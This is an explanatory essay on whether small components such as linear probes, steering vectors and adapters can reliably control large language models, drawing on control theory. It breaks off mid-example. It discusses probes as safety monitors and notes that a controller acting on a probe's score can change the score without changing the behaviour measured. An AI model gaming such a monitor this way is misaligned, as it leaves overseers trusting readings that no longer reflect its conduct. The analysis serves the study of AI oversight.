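# Can smaller systems reliably steer larger AI models from the inside?

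## What would it mean for a small system to steer a large model from the inside?

Steering a language model from the inside means changing what it writes by intervening in its internal computation, whereas a prompt changes only the input text. The components researchers attach to do this can be very small. Some are a single list of a few thousand numbers, used to steer a model with billions of parameters. Engineers have long controlled large machines with small devices, and the mathematics of doing so, called control theory, sometimes lets them prove that a device will work. How much of this applies to language models depends on what we mean by "small", "steering" and "reliable".

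### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then processes each vector on its own. Both steps compute a correction and add it to the vector that came in. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, write layer $k$ as

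$$z_{\text{attn}} = z_k + \text{Attn}_k(\text{Norm}(z_k)), \qquad z_{k+1} = z_{\text{attn}} + \text{MLP}_k(\text{Norm}(z_{\text{attn}}))$$

where $z_k$ holds the token vectors entering the layer, MLP is the feed-forward network and Norm is a rescaling that keeps the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

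The vectors computed along the way are the model's activations, and they change with every input. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the attention and feed-forward steps. They are set during training and stay fixed afterward. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts the parameter count of modern models between a billion and a trillion.

Each layer only adds to a running vector, so an outside component can also add to it at any layer without changing the weights. The added vector, called a steering vector, is a direction in activation space that shifts the model's behaviour, for example away from toxic language. A common way to compute one, which Skifstad and colleagues also use, is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average each set's activations at a given layer, and subtract one average from the other.

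A probe works in the opposite direction. It is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a learned weight, sums the results and adds an offset to get a score, $\zeta = w^\top h + b$. A high score might indicate that the text is toxic.

A low-rank adapter changes the weights themselves, but only along a few directions. A square weight matrix in a model of width 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-8 adapter changes that matrix by adding the product of two thin matrices, which have 65,536 entries in total.

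### The vocabulary of control

The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* (Pearson) introduces the subject with a household furnace. The house and its furnace are the plant, meaning the system being controlled. The thermostat is the controller, which sets the plant's input. It measures the room temperature, compares it with a target called the setpoint, and switches the gas on or off. When the setpoint steps from 55°F to 65°F at six in the morning, the furnace runs until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off, and starts again once the room is slightly too cool. The plant's state is the set of numbers that, together with future inputs, determines what it does next. Here those numbers are the temperatures of the air, the walls and the furnace, and the thermostat measures only the air temperature.

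A timer that ran the furnace for twenty minutes every hour would be an open-loop controller, because it fixes its input in advance. The thermostat uses feedback, because its input depends on measurements of the plant as it runs. The chapter illustrates the difference with a car's cruise control. An open-loop version, which sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, loses 5 mph on a 1% slope. A feedback version, which corrects the throttle in proportion to the speed error, loses only about 0.05 mph when the combined amplification around the loop is 100. But too much amplification can make a feedback system unstable, as when a public-address system picks up its own loudspeakers and squeals.

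Feedback also controls only what the sensor measures. A thermostat beside a lit fireplace leaves the study cold. The same chapter tells of a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. The textbook uses the story to show that automatic control is sometimes better than manual, but an automatic controller that acts on a probe's score can fail in the same way, by changing the score without changing what the probe is meant to measure.

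### Where a small system can attach

When the system being controlled is a language model, its state depends on which process we follow. Amo Alonso and Pavone distinguish four nested processes: mixing information across tokens, passing it through the layers, generating text token by token, and interacting with a user or other environment. Steering from the inside mostly concerns the passage through the layers, where each layer is treated as a time step and the activations are the state.

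| Arrangement | Reads | Changes | In control terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe used as a monitor | Activations | Nothing directly | Sensor and alarm |
| Fixed steering vector | Nothing | Activations | Open loop |
| Feedback steering | Activations | Activations | Feedback |
| Weaker supervisor | Training examples or the model's answers | Weights, through training | Feedback if its labels respond to the model's answers |

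A probe does not steer the model unless a person or a program acts on its alarm. A fixed steering vector adds the same numbers whether or not the model was about to misbehave. The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of steering "state-feedback", but by the textbook definition it is open loop, because the added vector does not depend on the activation that receives it. Low-rank adapters are harder to classify, because their output varies with the activation passing through them, but they do not compare anything with a target.

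Feedback steering joins a probe to a steering vector. In the version that Amo Alonso and Pavone describe, the designer sets an allowed band for the probe's score $\zeta$. While the score stays inside the band, the controller does nothing. If the score rises above the upper limit $\zeta_{\max}$, the controller adds

$$u = (\zeta_{\max} - \zeta)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

to the activation. Substituting $h + u$ into the probe's formula gives a new score of exactly $\zeta_{\max}$, and no shorter vector would achieve it. Skifstad and colleagues also scale their correction to the gap between a measured feature and its setpoint, but they choose its direction by calculating how a change at one layer will travel through the layers above.

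Supervision changes the model's weights instead, and the supervisor doesn't need to be present when the finished model runs. Amo Alonso and Pavone also count weight updates as feedback, in the slowest of their feedback loops.

### Four senses of "smaller"

The most quoted comparison of size is the number of parameters. Meta's Llama-3-8B has about 8 billion parameters, and its activations have 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe on one of those activations has 4,097 parameters (4,096 weights and an offset), or about one for every two million in the model.

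Control engineers more often measure size by the number of state variables. A simple thermostat has one, which records whether the furnace is on, and a linear probe has none, because it stores nothing from one token to the next. Given a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the model has about 4 million activation values at each layer. Skifstad and colleagues reduce this to 4,096 by intervening only on the final token.

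A probe also uses far less computation than the model, needing about 4,000 multiplications per reading while the model needs roughly 8 billion to process one token. A controller that takes little computation to run may still take a lot to design. For every layer, the method of Skifstad and colleagues needs a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix recording how each output number responds to each input number, and the computation needed to turn these matrices into a controller grows with the cube of the model's width. After that, their formula needs only two vectors and a target value per layer.

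Finally, a system may be smaller in capability. A language model that supervises a stronger one can have billions of parameters and keep a large state. It is small only in that it does the task less well than the stronger model, and the arithmetic of probes is irrelevant to whether it can supervise that model.

The ratio of one to two million also makes the probe look more capable than it is. By the time a probe takes its reading, the layers beneath it have already parsed the sentence, resolved its references and built whatever internal representation of toxicity the model has. Unlike a household thermometer, the probe depends on the system it measures to produce the representation it reads, and without those layers it could not classify a single sentence. The probe contributes only a direction, and a few thousand numbers are enough to specify a useful one only if the relevant feature lies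 along a direction. Amo Alonso and Pavone state this condition as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that features are approximately linearly decodable from intermediate activations. Where the hypothesis fails, no setting of the probe's 4,097 parameters will make it a good sensor.

### Three grades of reliability

That a small component can influence a large model is not in dispute. Reliability is a stronger claim, and it comes in grades.

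The weakest claim is that the component works on average over a set of test inputs. A component that succeeds 99% of the time still fails 10,000 times in a million requests, and the average doesn't show whether those failures are scattered or concentrated on the inputs an attacker would choose. A stronger claim is that the component works on nearly every input, even under distribution shift, when the inputs differ from those it was built on. The strongest claim is a proved bound on the worst case, which covers every input that meets the conditions of the proof, however rare or hostile. Nosrati and colleagues conclude that steering methods work well in practice but generally lack formal guarantees of success.

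Amo Alonso and Pavone draw a similar distinction between a benchmark, which measures typical behaviour on a fixed test set, and a certificate, which holds regardless of how prompts are distributed and states the conditions under which it can fail. The distinction is less clear in one of their own examples, which concerns the outputs a user can get a model to produce through successive prompts. Requiring an output to be reachable from every starting context is too strict, because a single adversarial context can rule out every output. They therefore require only that it be reachable from, say, 90% of contexts drawn from a chosen distribution. The result has a calculated confidence level, but it covers only contexts like those sampled, so it is closer to the middle grade than to a worst-case bound.

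Even a true worst-case bound on a probe's score may not prevent toxic text. The feedback formula above provably moves the score to the edge of its band whenever an activation strays outside. But if the probe misreads an unfamiliar kind of toxic text, the score can stay inside the band while the model produces that text. A worst-case guarantee can therefore depend on a probe that is reliable only on average. Nosrati and colleagues note that this kind of control depends on labelled probes and representative training data, and that its reliance on local linear approximations leaves safety over long outputs unresolved.

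### Alignment as a control problem

Several authors have proposed applying control engineering methods to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats safety as a feedback loop in which an AI system's decisions and people's responses to them shape later outcomes. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) draws on the safety analysis that engineers apply to physical systems.

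Perrier (2025) goes further in *Out of Control* and argues that formal optimal control theory should be central to alignment research. He thinks much existing work consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare, and that the field lacks a map of where different controls act and how they interfere with each other. He proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, from physical hardware through training and model internals to society. The controller at each layer would provide a performance guarantee that the layer above can rely on.

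Perrier works through a toy example. Let $w_t$ be the vector of the model's weights, $u_t$ the update that training applies, and $y_t$ a single behavioural score such as toxicity:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

Here $\xi_t$ and $v_t$ are random noise and $c$ is a known vector. For such linear systems, when the penalty grows as the square of the error, classical theory provides an optimal controller, an optimal estimator of the hidden weights, and a theorem that designing the two separately doesn't worsen performance.

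The example relies heavily on its assumptions, but a real model's behaviour is not a linear function of its weights, and no one has a suitable $c$. Even within the example, one score measures only the component of $w_t$ that lies along $c$, so noise in every other direction builds up unobserved. Perrier's equation for the estimator's steady state has a solution only if all the noise lies along a single direction, which is implausible for a model with billions of weights.

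Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and too nonlinear for such methods. He replies that stochastic and robust control are meant for uncertain systems, and that even approximate models can yield useful bounds. This is a fair answer to the charge that control theory needs perfect knowledge, but robust control does need a limit on how far the real system departs from the engineer's model of it, and someone has to establish that limit for a language model first. Perrier also considers the objection that a formal objective gives a system loopholes to exploit. He answers that any optimisation method has this problem, and that control theory at least has tools for planning against an adversary. However, those tools address only the loopholes that the designer has managed to describe.

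### What "stable" could mean

The Pearson chapter lists stability as an absolute requirement of any control system. Roughly, a stable system stays near its operating point after a small disturbance. There is no agreed definition of stability for language models. Classical stability usually concerns behavior over unlimited time, while a pass through a transformer ends after a fixed number of layers.

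Researchers have defined stability in different ways. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) measures how much the model's final internal vector moves when its input moves slightly in a chosen direction. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) uses "stability" to mean the consistency of outputs from one run to the next. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, studies loops in which each output becomes the next input. He points out that the classical theorems assume properties no one can verify for a model rewriting text under a prompt, such as a known limit on how strongly a change in input can change the output, so he defines his own regimes from measured similarity between successive texts. With the same model, repeated paraphrasing settled into a narrow range of meaning, while repeated negation kept changing the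 meaning without settling. Skifstad and colleagues bound the gap between a feature's measured strength and its setpoint.

A model can meet one of these definitions and fail another. A model that gives the same toxic answer on every run is perfectly consistent, and a steered model can hold its feature at the setpoint while remaining highly sensitive to small changes in wording. A stability theorem from engineering has no definite meaning for a language model until someone specifies which quantity stays within bounds and for which inputs.

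## How small can a controller be and still govern a large system?

Engineers often replace a model that has thousands of state variables with a reduced-order model that has only a handful. For stable linear systems they can calculate in advance how much accuracy this costs. In a linear system, doubling an input doubles its effect, and the effects of separate inputs add up. The system is stable if every disturbance dies away once the inputs stop. Its equations are

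$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx$$

where $x$ is the list of state variables, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change, $u$ the inputs and $y$ the outputs. The matrix $A$ describes how the state evolves on its own, $B$ how the inputs push it, and $C$ how it shows up in the outputs.

### What a small model can leave out

A state variable matters to a controller only if the inputs can change it and it affects the outputs. In a house, the temperature of an attic that the furnace cannot warm is uncontrollable, and the temperature of a garage that has no effect on the thermostat's reading is unobservable. An engineer who wants to know only how the gas valve affects the reading can delete both temperatures from the model without introducing any error. *Characterization of Information Channels for Asymptotic Mean Stationarity and Stochastic Stability* (2012) defines a whole system with $N$ state variables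 as controllable if the inputs can take it from any state to any other in at most $N$ steps.

Most state variables lie between these extremes, so engineers need a measure of degree. In a system with a single state variable, $\dot{x} = -ax + bu$, and output $y = cx$, the number $P = b^2/2a$ measures how easily the input moves the state. Pushing the state from rest to $x$ takes input energy of at least $x^2/P$, where energy means the squared signal added up over time. The number $Q = c^2/2a$ measures how visible the state is in the output, because a system that starts at $x$ and receives no input produces output energy of $Qx^2$.

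Neither number is a safe guide alone. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $c = 1000$, $P$ is only 0.0001, and an engineer who looked only at how easily the input moves the state would delete it. But $Q$ is a million, so the slightest movement has a large effect on the output. The Hankel singular value combines the two:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{PQ} = \frac{|bc|}{2a} = 10$$

Measuring $x$ in different units changes $P$ and $Q$ but leaves $\sigma$ alone. In a system with $n$ state variables, $P$ and $Q$ become matrices, and there are $n$ Hankel singular values, the square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector that lies along one of its special directions.)

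Balanced truncation uses these values to shrink a model:

1. The engineer solves two matrix equations for $P$ and $Q$.
2. A change of coordinates turns $P$ and $Q$ into the same diagonal matrix, with the Hankel values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$ down its diagonal. Each new state variable is a mixture of the old ones.
3. The engineer decides how many of the new variables, $r$, to keep, starting from the largest value.
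4. Deleting the rows and columns of $A$, $B$ and $C$ that belong to the other variables leaves the reduced model.

The change of coordinates is what makes the deletion safe. As *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations* (2020) explains, in balanced coordinates the states that are hard to reach are also hard to observe, so no variable with a small value can have a large hidden effect like the one in the example. The same paper credits Pernebo and Silverman (1982) with the proof that the reduced model is itself stable, and Enns (1984) with the error bound

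$$\|y - \hat{y}\| \;\le\; 2(\sigma_{r+1} + \dots + \sigma_n)\,\|u\|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the reduced model's output, both models start from rest, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the square root of a signal's energy. The bound holds for every input, including any an adversary might choose.

The one-variable system shows where the factor of two comes from. Under a constant input of 1, its output settles at $bc/a = 20$, twice its Hankel value, and deleting the only state variable removes all of that output.

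Suppose a four-variable system has Hankel values 10, 4, 0.05 and 0.01. Keeping two variables gives an error of at most $2(0.05 + 0.01) = 0.12$ per unit of input. The full system can amplify some inputs at least tenfold, so the error is small by comparison. Keeping only one variable raises the bound to 8.12. A cleverer method wouldn't help much, because no one-variable linear model of this system can have a worst-case error below 4, the largest value it leaves out. *A Balanced Truncation Primer* points out that engineers can also start with the largest error they can tolerate and work out how many variables they need. It adds that balanced truncation doesn't always find the best model of a given size, but finding the best one may be computationally difficult.

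The bound would still be 0.12 if the system had ten thousand state variables and the 9,998 smallest Hankel values summed to 0.06. But if each of those 9,998 had a different value close to 0.001, the bound would be about 20, too large to be a useful guarantee for the two-variable model. So a large system has a good small model when its Hankel values fall off quickly, and an engineer has to calculate them to find out. *On the Input-Output Behavior of a Geothermal Energy Storage* (2022), which applies the method to a model of an underground heat store, interprets the sum of the discarded values physically, as the output energy that the reduced model loses if every balanced variable starts at one and no input follows.

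All this depends on the system being linear and stable. *Infinite-dimensional bilinear and stochastic balanced truncation with error bounds* (2018) notes that for some systems driven by random noise, no bound proportional to the discarded values holds, and derives a different kind of bound for them. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies linear balanced truncation during training to neural networks whose layers contain linear dynamical systems. A transformer's layers are not linear, so the bound as it stands doesn't apply to them.

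A good small model also doesn't guarantee a good small controller. The bound applies to two models that receive the same input. When a controller's input depends on the plant's output, the variables deleted to make the small model can affect the controller in return, and may even make the loop unstable.

### How much information a controller needs

Unstable state variables grow on their own unless something counteracts them. Balanced truncation in the form above can't rank them, because an output that grows without limit has infinite energy. A controller still can't ignore them, and it must receive information about them at or above a minimum rate.

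Suppose a system has one state variable, $x$, which doubles at each step before the controller adds its input, $u$: $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$. A sensor measures $x$ and sends the controller $R$ bits per step. If the controller initially knows only that $x$ lies in an interval of width 1, the interval is 2 wide after one step, because the input can shift it but can't shrink it. A message of $R$ bits distinguishes $2^R$ cases, so it can cut the width to $2/2^R$. At one bit per step, the message only cancels the doubling. At any higher average rate, the uncertainty shrinks and the controller can bring $x$ back toward zero.

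With several unstable directions, the controller's uncertainty is a region whose volume grows at each step by the product of the unstable eigenvalues' magnitudes. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ of a discrete-time system is unstable if its magnitude is 1 or more. The data-rate theorem states that a controller can stabilise a linear system only if the feedback channel carries

$$R > \sum_{|\lambda_i| \ge 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i| \quad \text{bits per step}$$

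and that some coding scheme succeeds at any rate above this limit. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), several groups reached this formula under different assumptions. Tatikonda and Mitter proved a general version for systems without noise, and Nair and Evans proved one for noisy systems in which the average squared size of the state must stay bounded.

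For unstable eigenvalues of 2 and 1.5, the limit is $1 + 0.585 = 1.585$ bits per step. At one bit per step, the region of uncertainty grows by half each step and is more than 3,000 times its original size after twenty steps. Eight bits every five steps is just enough, because eight bits can shrink the region by a factor of up to $2^8 = 256$, while five steps expand it by a factor of $3^5 = 243$. The limit is the same for ten state variables or ten thousand, provided all the others are stable, because those die down on their own.

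In its standard form, the theorem assumes that the sensor's encoder and the controller both have the plant's exact equations, including the unstable eigenvalues and the effect of each input. It also assumes that they share a code and store enough past information to interpret each message. An engineer who believes that a variable doubles at each step might provide 1.2 bits per step, which is above the limit of 1. If the variable actually grows by a factor of 2.5, the limit is 1.32 bits, and the controller will fail to stabilize it. A separate literature covers plants for which the controller has only approximate equations, and *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) studies the case in which the growth factor itself varies unpredictably.

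The theorem also doesn't specify how much memory or computation the controller needs. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* considers noisy channels, which can corrupt messages. It argues that a controller with finite memory can't determine how much uncertainty it faces and so can't interpret what it receives. Even with unlimited memory, most noisy channels allow only a weak guarantee, in which the probability of a very large excursion falls as a power of its size, much more slowly than the tail of a bell curve. An unstable plant can then appear well controlled for long periods and still make an occasional extreme excursion.

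The number of bits is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a component attached to a language model. A probe that reports its score as a 16-bit number for every token sends about ten times the 1.585 bits in the example. But those bits help only if they describe the directions in which the model's behaviour is getting worse. A linear probe without memory reports on a single direction, and a more precise score gives no information about the others.

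The theorem only partly carries over to nonlinear systems. *Invariance Properties* reports that close to an equilibrium, the minimum rate is still the sum of the logarithms, calculated from a linear approximation. Keeping a nonlinear system inside a larger region and recovering it from any starting point are different problems. A limit calculated from a language model's response to small changes around one prompt would therefore be of little use for a very different kind of prompt.

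### How many responses a controller needs

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, counted a controller's possible responses instead of bits. According to Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, his law of the same name holds that a controller with more possible actions can cope with a wider range of disturbances.

The proof is by counting. Suppose that under any fixed response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then two disturbances can lead to the same outcome only if the controller responds to them differently, so with three responses, at most three disturbances can share an outcome. Twelve disturbances therefore produce at least $12/3 = 4$ outcomes, and holding the outcome to a single value takes at least twelve responses.

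A household thermostat copes with endless varieties of weather by turning a furnace on or off. This is consistent with the law, partly because the thermostat acts repeatedly. Choosing between on and off once a minute for an hour gives $2^{60}$ possible sequences, more than a billion billion. The supposition in the proof also fails here, because the house smooths out most of the weather, so many different disturbances lead to the same temperature under the same response.

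Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, similarly argues that Ashby's concept is "a limited tautology" and not a generally applicable law. He writes that treating it as an empirical truth ignores a wide class of contradictory phenomena and may cause designers to miss options, though he accepts it as one strategy that suits certain control problems. A fixed steering vector illustrates his point. It applies the same response to every prompt, so it could not reduce the number of outcomes if each prompt led to a different one. It can still reduce toxicity, because the large model may answer many different prompts acceptably once the vector is in place. The law becomes a serious constraint when different prompts need different corrections, so that a vector which helps with one does harm with another.

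### Must a good controller contain a model?

The best-known claim about how small a controller can be is the title of a paper by Conant and Ashby (1970), *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the title were true in its ordinary sense, a very small component could never regulate a large language model well, because it could not contain a model of anything so complicated.

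The theorem itself is much more modest. A random event $S$ occurs in the system, the regulator responds with $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. Conant and Ashby define success as making the entropy of the outcomes as small as possible:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_k p(z_k) \log p(z_k)$$

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero when the same outcome always occurs. Suppose a regulator's response to the same system event sometimes produces outcome $z_a$ and sometimes $z_b$. The regulator could lower the entropy by shifting probability toward whichever outcome is more common overall, so it is not optimal. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome for each system event. It may still choose at random among responses that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby count this as unnecessary complexity. Without this randomness, the response is a function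 of the system event, $R = h(S)$, and this function is what they mean by a model.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through a case with three equally likely system events. For one event, the regulator tosses a coin between two responses that lead to different outcomes. Overall, one outcome occurs five times in six and the other once in six, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chooses the response that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy falls to zero and the regulator's response becomes a function of the system event.

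Critics object to almost every step from this result to the title. The function $h$ may be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens counts as a model. It may also simply copy its input. The proof assumes that the regulator has perfect information about the system, which no probe has about a language model. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result. The *Straightforward Explanation* borrows the example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. Conant and Ashby themselves acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, but call them unnecessarily complex.

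It is also unclear how far the result applies to feedback. Conant and Ashby describe regulation by error as "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. Their example of better regulation is a cow, which reacts to cold air on its skin before its blood cools. They say the theorem covers both arrangements. In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter argues that it excludes ordinary thermostats, which measure the temperature of the room and not the disturbances that change it. Others reply that one can redraw the feedback loop as a chain of time steps. This gives the diagram the right shape, but the thermostat still lacks the complete information that the proof requires.

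People continue to cite the theorem despite these weaknesses. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes its influence but reports that critics have faulted its loose definitions and a proof that doesn't clearly establish its main claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) finds the theorem inspiring but not useful for neural networks, because its premises are highly unlikely to hold in real settings. Yet *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that machines could be conscious, fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model.

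John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) repairs the theorem by changing the problem. His regulator receives information in two rounds, and it has to choose what to store from the first round before it learns its task in the second. Someone who reads a weather report in the morning, and knows they will only have to decide whether to take an umbrella, needs to remember just one bit. If they could later be asked about anything in the report, they have to remember all of it.

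Wentworth proves that such a regulator must store the full posterior distribution of the system's state, meaning the probability of each possible state given the first round of information. The proof assumes that the regulator's decisions are optimal, that information arrives in separate rounds, and that the regulator stores as little as possible. It also assumes that whenever two sets of beliefs about the system differ, some possible task calls for different actions under each. The result supports the view that a controller with broad duties needs a detailed model, but it applies only to optimal controllers. A controller that settles for acceptable results may need a less detailed model.

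Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, redefine "model". They call a regulator good if there is a set of joint states of regulator and environment that contains only acceptable states and that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can list the environment states that this set pairs with each internal state of the regulator, and treat each list as the regulator's beliefs in that state. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as the regulator acts and receives new readings. In this sense every good regulator has a model, but the model depends partly on the observer and may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state and holds a door open by being there. Virgo and colleagues explicitly reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a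 model. Their theorem sets no lower limit on the size of a controller.

### Matching the outside world

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle, published in the 1970s, is more precise about what a controller must contain. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, Wonham (2018) puts it informally: if a controller has to follow certain signals, it needs an internal copy of whatever process produces them. The model has to cover these outside signals but need not include the plant, which is the system being controlled.

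Cruise control shows how small such a model can be. The proportional version described earlier always loses a little speed on a hill, because with no error there would be no extra throttle. If the controller also keeps a running total of the error and adds throttle in proportion to that total, the car can settle only at exactly the right speed, because the total keeps changing as long as any error remains. This works on any constant slope the engine can manage and for a heavier or lighter car, provided the loop stays stable. The running total is a single state variable. It stays constant when the error is zero, just as the slope does, and in that sense it is a model of the slope.

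On a road that rises and falls in a regular wave, a running total no longer removes the error. The controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency as the hills, which takes two state variables. If it has to regulate several outputs, it needs a copy of the oscillator for each one. *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (2014) calls this a "p-copy" of the outside system, where $p$ is the number of outputs. So with three outputs disturbed by one wave, the controller needs six state variables, regardless of how many the plant has.

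Wonham separates two versions of the principle. If a controller uses error feedback and regulates perfectly, it must contain an internal model. If it still regulates perfectly when the parameters of the plant and the outside world change slightly, it must have both error feedback and an internal model. The proofs also assume that the whole system settles from any starting state and the controller can detect the outside signals while regulation is perfect.

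An explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, says that every word in the usual summary of the result needs qualification. The proof assumes that while the error is zero, the controller runs on its own internal dynamics and does not react to the plant. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) points out that noise breaks this assumption, because the controller has to keep reacting to stay within an acceptable margin. It also warns that the theorem may provide a weaker kind of model than the name suggests. For nonlinear plants, *The Algorithmic Regulator* lists further conditions, including that a set of "regulator equations" has smooth solutions. Even then, some of the guarantees hold only near the desired behaviour.

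If an activation score drifted by a constant amount, one running total could in principle correct it. Messages from a user trying to provoke a language model are a different kind of outside signal. People change tactics when one fails, so no fixed oscillator or running total can reproduce what they will type next.

### Narrow aims and broad aims

None of these results contains a term for the plant's total size. The minimum controller size depends on how many directions are unstable, how much of the plant affects the outputs of interest, how varied the disturbances are and how precise the control must be. A plant with a billion state variables can therefore be easier to control than one with ten.

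The number of state variables a model needs can depend heavily on which outputs matter. Consider a plant with 10,000 independent state variables, each with its own input and output and a Hankel value of 1. If the engineer cares about only one output, the other 9,999 values fall to zero, and a model with a single state variable is exact. If all the outputs matter, no linear model with fewer than 10,000 state variables can have a worst-case error below 1.

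Making a language model's text less toxic resembles the first case. The designer cares about one property, and some reduction on average is enough. If the model already represents toxicity along a single direction, a component with a few thousand parameters has enough capacity to reduce it. Ensuring that the model never writes toxic text is much harder. There is still only one property to control, but the controller must handle every form the request might take, including insults in code, dialect, fiction or a language the designer doesn't speak.

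Good conduct in every situation is closer to the second case. It covers honesty, privacy, medical caution and much else, and the right action in one setting can be wrong in another. A controller that had to judge all this for itself would satisfy Wentworth's last condition, since almost any fact about the situation might matter to some task. Ashby's counting argument also applies, because different situations call for different corrections. Both arguments imply that such a controller has to store and distinguish far more than a probe or a steering vector can.

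A small controller could serve a broad aim by relying on what the large model already contains, as a simple doorstop relies on the door and the floor. The model may already have a good representation of how to behave, and the controller might only need to strengthen it. The theorems don't rule this out. But the controller would then depend on the model's own judgement, and where that judgement was wrong, the controller's few thousand numbers would contain no independent information for correcting it.

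## What goes wrong when a controller ignores part of the system?

A controller designed on a reduced-order model still has to run on the full system. Its sensors pick up parts of the system that the model leaves out, and its actuators disturb them. Engineers call this spillover. Spillover can make the system unstable even when the controller works perfectly on the reduced model.

### Vibrations in a solar power satellite

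The control engineer Mark Balas analysed spillover in 1978, in papers on flexible structures. Balas (1981), in *SPS Flexible System Control Assessment Analysis*, applied the analysis to a proposed satellite that would collect solar energy in orbit and beam it to Earth as microwaves. Such structures could be up to 100 km across. They would be heavy overall but light for their size, and very flexible. Many of their vibrations would be slower than one cycle per second and would die out slowly because they had little natural damping. The satellite would still have to keep its antenna pointed accurately at the ground.

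A flexible structure vibrates in distinct patterns called modes, each with its own frequency. In theory there are infinitely many. The more modes the onboard computer has to track, the longer it takes to calculate each command, and a command that arrives too late can strengthen the vibration it was supposed to suppress. An engineer therefore chooses a few critical modes to control and leaves out the rest, the residual modes. Balas writes the result as

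$$\dot v_N = A_N v_N + B_N f, \qquad \dot v_R = A_R v_R + B_R f, \qquad y = C_N v_N + C_R v_R$$

where $v_N$ describes the modelled modes, $v_R$ the residual modes, $f$ the commands to the actuators and $y$ the sensor readings. The term $C_R v_R$ is observation spillover, which Lin, Lin and colleagues (1979), in *Actively Controlled Structures Theory*, define as contamination of the sensor outputs by the residual modes. The term $B_R f$ is control spillover, the excitation of residual modes by the actuators.

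In these equations, the two groups of modes affect each other only through the controller. The sensor reading includes residual vibration, which the controller treats as movement in the modes it models. When the actuator carries out the controller's command, it also pushes on the residual modes, and the changed vibration enters the next reading. If the pushes from this unintended feedback loop come at the wrong moments, the vibration grows.

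Many controllers act on a running estimate of the system's state, which they update by comparing each raw reading with a prediction. *Finite-dimensional output stabilization for a class of linear distributed parameter systems* (Grüne and Meurer, 2021) shows that the feedback loop then passes through this estimate. The controller treats the ignored part's contribution to the reading as a prediction error, so it keeps correcting an estimate that may have been right.

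The feedback loop forms only when both kinds of spillover are present. Balas proved that a damped structure with a suitably designed controller stays stable if there is no observation spillover, however strongly the actuators excite the residual modes. If there is observation spillover, his proof guarantees stability only when that spillover is below a limit, which falls toward zero as the natural damping does. Control spillover also lowers the limit. A structure that exceeds the limit may still be stable.

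In 1978 Balas illustrated the mechanism by simulating a beam supported at each end. With one sensor and one actuator at different points, the controller managed three vibration modes effectively. He then added a fourth mode that the controller's model omitted, and the two kinds of spillover together destabilised that mode. When he filtered the fourth mode out of the sensor signal, only control spillover remained, and its effect was negligible.

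### A worked example

Two variables are enough to reproduce this. Suppose the modelled part of a plant is $x$, which grows by 10% per step unless the controller acts, and the ignored part is $r$, which shrinks by 5% per step on its own:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = 0.95r_t + bu_t, \qquad y_t = x_t + cr_t$$

The number $b$ sets the control spillover, and $c$ sets the observation spillover. The engineer, who doesn't know about $r$, assumes the reading $y$ equals $x$ and chooses $u_t = -0.6y_t$. In the engineer's model, $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t - 0.6x_t = 0.5x_t$, so any disturbance halves at each step.

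Substituting the true reading gives

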